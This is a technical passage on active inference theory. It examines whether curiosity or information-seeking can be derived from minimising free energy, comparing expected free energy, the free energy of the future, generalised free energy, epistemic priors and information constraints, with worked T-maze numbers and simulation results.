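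Optimism can also reduce curiosity. In the one-step version of the T-maze from the previous section, if the rat's beliefs are undistorted, the cue scores 1.56 and an arm scores 1.89. If the rat can adjust its beliefs, it becomes 89% sure that whichever arm it is considering is the right one. The arm's score falls to 1.19, and the rat skips the cue. With log preferences of +1 and −1 instead of +2 and −2, it still visits the cue, which scores 0.93 against 1.07 for an arm. Under expected free energy, symmetric preferences never made the rat skip the cue. Parr and Friston's generalised agent visited the cue in their four-step simulation, so the effect depends on the details of the task and on how the agent computes its beliefs.

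The problem is smaller when events are predictable. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) points out that if the starting state is known and each action has only one possible result, beliefs that depart from the true dynamics incur an infinite penalty. The paper compares several kinds of inference on 5,000 small random decision problems. Some standard methods planned well when transitions were nearly deterministic, but a method designed for planning did better than all of them when transitions were highly random. Some of the standard methods also commit to fixed sequences of actions and cannot react to events, so optimism does not explain the whole gap. The comparison did not include generalised free energy, but Parr and Friston's policies are also fixed sequences.

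Levine's remedy fixes the agent's beliefs about what follows each action to the true transition probabilities, so that it can choose its actions but can't assume they will turn out well. Applying this to generalised free energy would make the complexity of future states zero, leaving only risk and ambiguity. The agent would then again choose between policies by expected free energy.

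## Whether information-seeking follows from minimising free energy

Parr and Friston argue that curiosity follows from minimising free energy, but their argument holds only if expected free energy is the right way to extend variational free energy to future observations. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, derived a different extension, which gives an agent no reason to look for information.

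### The free energy of the future

Variational free energy compares the beliefs an agent reaches after an observation, Q(s | o), with its model, P(o, s). To extend it to a future step, Millidge and colleagues keep both terms and average over the outcomes that a policy is expected to produce. They call the result the free energy of the future:

FEF = E[ln Q(s | o) − ln P(o, s)]

Expected free energy looks almost the same:

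G = E[ln Q(s | π) − ln P(o, s)]

The first formula uses the agent's belief after the outcome and the second uses its belief before it. Subtracting one from the other leaves

FEF − G = E[ln Q(s | o) − ln Q(s | π)] = epistemic value

Expected free energy is the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the epistemic term is "present by construction" and does not come from variational inference.

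They prefer their own extension partly because it bounds expected surprise, which here means the average of −ln P(o) under the agent's preferences, or minus extrinsic value. The two quantities relate to it as follows:

- FEF = expected surprise + inference error
- G = expected surprise + inference error − epistemic value

Inference error is the average divergence of the agent's beliefs from the exact posterior, so it is never negative and FEF is never below expected surprise. G is an upper bound on expected surprise only if the error is at least as large as the information the agent expects to gain. With exact inference, G falls below expected surprise whenever the agent expects to gain information, and seeking more information widens the gap.

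Millidge and colleagues also claim that the free energy of the future discourages exploration. They split it into accuracy and complexity, as one can with variational free energy:

FEF = −E[ln P(o | s)] + E[KL(Q(s | o) ‖ Q(s | π))]

The last term is information gain with a plus sign, but minimising the total does not always make an agent avoid learning. With exact inference, FEF equals expected surprise, as their appendix shows, because any information gain improves accuracy by as much as it adds to complexity. In the one-step T-maze, FEF is 2.254 at the centre, at the cue and in either arm, so the rat is indifferent to the cue.

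The penalty applies if the model contains only the agent's predictions and no preferences. FEF is then the entropy of the predicted outcomes, so the agent with two closed boxes would leave both shut, because the outcome of waiting has an entropy of zero and the outcome of opening a box has an entropy of 0.69. The agent has no reason to seek information in either case, which is enough for the argument against expected free energy.

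This weakens the *reductio*. It may show that a creature that minimises free energy must expect to choose policies that minimise it, but not which formula measures a policy's free energy. A creature that expected to minimise the free energy of the future would be just as consistent without being curious.

Millidge and colleagues also examine a proof in Parr's doctoral thesis that is meant to derive expected free energy as a bound. The proof works only if observing an outcome leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged. The information gain is then zero, so the proof cannot explain why an agent would seek information.

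Millidge and colleagues accept one reasonable reply as a practical argument. As an agent resolves its uncertainty, epistemic value shrinks to zero and expected free energy approaches expected surprise. What the agent learned early on may also help it reach better outcomes later. But they point out that researchers justify hand-made exploration bonuses in the same way. They do not oppose using expected free energy, and they leave open whether a derivation exists in continuous time, where the theory began.

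### Their alternative

Millidge and colleagues propose another objective, the free energy of the expected future. The name is easily confused with Parr and Friston's phrase "the free energy expected in the future", which refers to G. The new objective is the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it wants:

KL(Q(o, s | π) ‖ P(o, s))

The agent keeps an unbiased model for prediction and a biased copy that describes its preferences. Once an outcome has occurred, the objective becomes variational free energy, so the agent can use the same objective for both perception and planning.

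The formula contains the same epistemic term as expected free energy, and Millidge and colleagues infer that the two kinds of agent will explore identically. But as they note, the new objective equals G minus ambiguity. G is risk plus ambiguity, so only risk remains if the biased model shares the agent's posterior, as their derivation assumes. This objective rewards varied outcomes whether or not they carry information. In the one-step T-maze, risk is 1.561 everywhere, so the rat has no more reason to visit the cue than to stay in the centre, where the colour is random.

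### Applying the test to generalised free energy

Generalised free energy also covers past and future with one formula. Millidge and colleagues say it differs from their own proposal in two ways. Parr and Friston use a single model with preferences as an extra factor. They also give the agent separate beliefs about outcomes and states instead of one joint belief, and this separation produces the information term.

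For a future step, generalised free energy is

𝓖 = E[ln Q(o | π) + ln Q(s | π) − ln P(o, s)]

where P(o, s) now stands for the likelihood, the transition probabilities and the preferences multiplied together. The first two terms subtract the entropy of outcomes and the entropy of states. Yet the average E runs over a joint distribution in which outcomes depend on states, and the entropy of that distribution is smaller than the sum:

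H(o, s) = H(o) + H(s) − I(o; s)

Adding the separate entropies counts the shared information twice. The surplus, I(o; s), is the epistemic value.

If we use the joint entropy instead, the agent's belief is Q(o, s | π) = P(o | s)Q(s | π). The likelihood then appears once in the beliefs and once in the model, with opposite signs, and cancels:

𝓖 with joint entropy = complexity − extrinsic value

The mutual information term cancels out. Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, proves a similar cancellation for a planning model whose beliefs about the future follow its own predictions, leaving only the prior over policies and the preferences.

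One could also make the formula consistent by treating outcomes and states as independent throughout, including in the average. At the cue, the agent would then give some probability to seeing green in the context that always produces blue. This combination has zero probability under its model, so the objective would be infinite. The information term in the 2019 objective therefore depends on combining separate entropies with a joint average, so it is built in, though less visibly than in expected free energy.

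The same mismatch undermines Parr and Friston's claim that generalised free energy is an upper bound on expected surprise. If the rat's beliefs match its model's predictions, complexity is zero and the objective at the cue is 1.561, which is less than the expected surprise of 2.254. The claim holds only when complexity is at least as large as epistemic value.

| Objective in the one-step T-maze | Centre | Cue | Either arm |
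|---|---|---|---|
| Expected free energy, or generalised free energy with zero complexity | 2.254 | 1.561 | 1.886 |
| Free energy of the future, exact inference | 2.254 | 2.254 | 2.254 |
| Free energy of the expected future | 1.561 | 1.561 | 1.561 |
| Generalised free energy with joint entropy and zero complexity | 2.254 | 2.254 | 2.254 |

### Which preferences are allowed

Even if we accept expected free energy as a starting point, its forms are hard to reconcile. Champion, Bowman and colleagues try to derive four of them from one definition in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*. The two familiar forms are information gain plus extrinsic value, and risk plus ambiguity. The third measures risk over states instead of outcomes, and the fourth rearranges the third.

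If they start from risk over outcomes plus ambiguity, they can recover all four, two of them as upper bounds. But this requires outcomes to depend on states in the same way in the future the agent wants as in the one it predicts. Its preferences over outcomes must then be ones that some set of preferences over states would produce:

preferences over outcomes = A × preferences over states

Suppose there are two states and two outcomes, and each state produces its own outcome 60% of the time and the other 40%. To give the first outcome a preference of 0.8, an agent would need preferences of 2 and −1 over the states, but probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. Its preference for either outcome can therefore only be between 0.4 and 0.6.

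The rat in the T-maze breaks this rule. Its log preferences of +2 for reward and −2 for no reward make reward about 55 times as probable as no reward. No preferences over states would produce that ratio, because even the better arm yields reward only nine times as often as no reward.

Starting from risk over states avoids the restriction. This definition also follows from assuming that the agent will reach its preferred states, a justification that Champion and colleagues trace to the 2022 textbook. However, it gives only two of the four forms, and not the one with information gain. The definition that does give the information-gain form has no derivation. Champion and colleagues stress that working agents can still use either definition. The conflict arises when a modeller needs preferences over both states and outcomes, or wants to move freely between the forms.

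They also object that Parr and Friston (2019) equate preferences with model evidence. Evidence is the probability that a model gives to an observation, and an agent can want things it does not expect. Champion and colleagues show what follows if preferences leave both the likelihood and the posterior unchanged. The posterior calculated with the preferences C must then match the one calculated without them. The likelihood appears in both and cancels, which leaves

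P(s) / P(s | C) = P(o) / P(o | C)

The right-hand side is the same for every state, so P(s) must equal P(s | C), which means the agent's expectations about states would have to match its preferences exactly. Champion and colleagues find this problem only in older presentations of the theory. Parr and Friston remark that preferences are not evidence under the generalised scheme, so the complaint applies to their account of expected free energy.

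Friston, Da Costa and colleagues offered a defence based on physics in 2023, which Champion and colleagues summarise. In systems with almost no random fluctuations, the different forms of expected free energy coincide, but ambiguity is also close to zero and plays no part in describing the system. Friston and colleagues keep the ambiguity term in applications so that agents seek out unambiguous situations and behave like these systems. This is a reason to include the term, but not a derivation of it for agents with noisy senses, which are the agents that have ambiguity to avoid.

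### Putting the information term in openly

Several engineers have accepted that minimising ordinary free energy does not produce information-seeking, and have looked for a clean way to add it. They want to plan by message passing, a method of inference in which each part of a model exchanges short summaries with its neighbours. The usual objective for message passing is the Bethe free energy, which sums a local term for each part of the model and corrects for variables that several parts share.

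Agents that minimise free energy alone do not seek information, according to van de Laar, Koudahl and colleagues (2022) in *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models*. They describe expected free energy as "explicitly constructed to elicit information-seeking behavior". Their method instead makes the agent commit to a specific predicted outcome at each future step, to express the assumption that it will observe something. The agent can then plan later steps based on what it would have seen. In simulated T-mazes, this agent obtained the expected reward in significantly more scenarios than one using expected free energy. Because the method has no explicit information term, it comes closer than the others to deriving information-seeking from free energy minimisation, but the researchers still added the constraint because minimising free energy alone produced no curiosity.

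Koudahl, van de Laar and colleagues later built a message passing method on generalised free energy. Nuijten and colleagues object to the method's mutual information term. This term does explicitly what the separate entropies do in Parr and Friston's formula, so the information term is again assumed rather than derived.

#### Epistemic priors

Nuijten and colleagues keep variational free energy as the only objective and change the model. They multiply it by three extra factors, called epistemic priors. These favour:

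- plans that keep many future states open
- states whose outcomes are easy to predict
- outcomes that reveal the model's parameters

Each factor is the exponential of an entropy or an information gain, so taking logarithms puts the missing terms into the objective:

F = average G + complexity + constant

Nuijten and colleagues say that they constructed the priors to produce this result. The priors also change with the agent's current beliefs about the future. Nuijten and colleagues have shown that planning by expected free energy can be written as variational inference, but the information-seeking is built into the priors. An advantage of their formulation is that standard inference software can now do the planning.

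Besides the T-maze, they tested their agent in a "Reactivity Maze", where a hidden context determines which of two locations is worth +1 and which −1. To collect the +1, the agent has to keep a control knob at its highest setting. At lower settings, its moves may drop it into a safe location worth 0.33. It can visit a cue, but this takes a step and then sends it to a random place. Each agent played 200 episodes.

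| Agent | Visited cue | Reached right goal | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 94% | 0.96 |
| Standard expected free energy | 66% | 61% | 0.56 |
| Planning without epistemic terms | 0% | 17% | 0.18 |
| Inference that assumes success | 0% | 0% | 0.33 |

Sophisticated inference is a version of expected free energy planning that works out how the agent's beliefs will change at each future step. Both this version and the agent with epistemic priors can make plans that depend on what happens, while the standard version scores fixed sequences of actions. This explains most of the differences among the top three rows, all of which include an information term.

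In a third test, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the nine squares around it. The agent with epistemic priors and the planner without them both succeeded in 89% of 100 episodes. An agent using inference that assumes success reached the goal in 4%. A separate drive for information made no difference because moving around already revealed the key and the door.

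Waldeck (2026), in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, extends epistemic priors to agents that are still learning their model. The information term again depends on which beliefs are treated as independent. A standard shortcut treats beliefs about parameters as independent of beliefs about states and outcomes, which makes the expected information about parameters exactly zero. Waldeck restores this information by giving each future step its own copy of the parameter beliefs.

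In a maze where the agent had to learn which places gave clear observations, Waldeck's agent reached the goal in 95.8 of 100 episodes on average, compared with 81.4 for a planner without information terms. When Waldeck removed the drive to learn about observations but kept the penalty for ambiguity, the agent never reached the goal, because every unvisited place looked ambiguous and it stayed near the start. Waldeck designed the tasks so that only an agent that learned its model would find the safe route, and notes that simple optimism does best when there is one path and a strict deadline.

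#### An information constraint

Kouw's proposal, from August 2026, treats information as a requirement. The agent minimises the Bethe free energy, but the information it expects to gain must be at least as large as the entropy of its preferences. Solving this problem gives

Q(π) ∝ P(π) exp(extrinsic value + γ × epistemic value)

The multiplier γ weights the information term according to how strongly the constraint must act. If the agent's preferences already lead it to enough information, γ is zero and the agent has no drive to explore. If γ is 1, the formula is expected free energy. Kouw says that constraints of this kind express desired outcomes and should not count as prior knowledge, so the information term is an explicit assumption. Expected free energy is then one member of a family of formulas with different values of γ, and the construction gives no reason to prefer a value of 1.

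Kouw compared this agent with one that minimises expected free energy and with Q-MDP, a planner that assumes its uncertainty will disappear without it having to seek information. In a T-maze, this agent and the expected free energy agent visited the cue and found the reward in all 200 trials, while Q-MDP found the reward in 82%. With γ fixed at 1, the first two agents' beliefs about policies were identical to within rounding error.

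The agents differed on a grid where the cue lay at the end of a long detour. The constrained agent always visited the cue and reached the right goal in 84% of trials. The expected free energy agent never visited it and succeeded in 45%, and Q-MDP succeeded in 37%. But no policy could provide as much information as the constraint required, so γ rose to its cap of 1,000 and information almost completely outweighed preferences. When Kouw gave the expected free energy agent preferences that penalised losses more heavily, it visited the cue every time and failed in one of 200 trials. Changing the preferences therefore improved the success rate more than adding the constraint did.

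In a third task, agents could either visit a cue or learn where an unfamiliar gate led. The constrained agent tried the gate for 29 trials before switching to the cue, and chose correctly in 90.5% of all trials. The expected free energy agent switched sooner and chose correctly in 95.5%, while the Q-MDP agent scored 49%.

None of these 2026 comparisons includes a planner that values only reward but can predict how its own beliefs will change. Such a planner would visit a cue because doing so would help it get the reward. Millidge and colleagues suspect that this kind of planning could produce optimal exploration if the agent modelled several connected time steps and its own learning. The experiments show that an information term helps planners that cannot predict changes in their own beliefs, but not that every good planner needs one.

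Defenders of expected free energy can still reply that it was never meant to be a bound. In Parr and Friston's first scheme, it sets the agent's prior over policies, and a model may contain any prior that describes the agent well. This answers the objection that G falls below expected surprise. But it also makes curiosity an assumption about the agent, like its preferences, which has to be justified by how people and animals behave.
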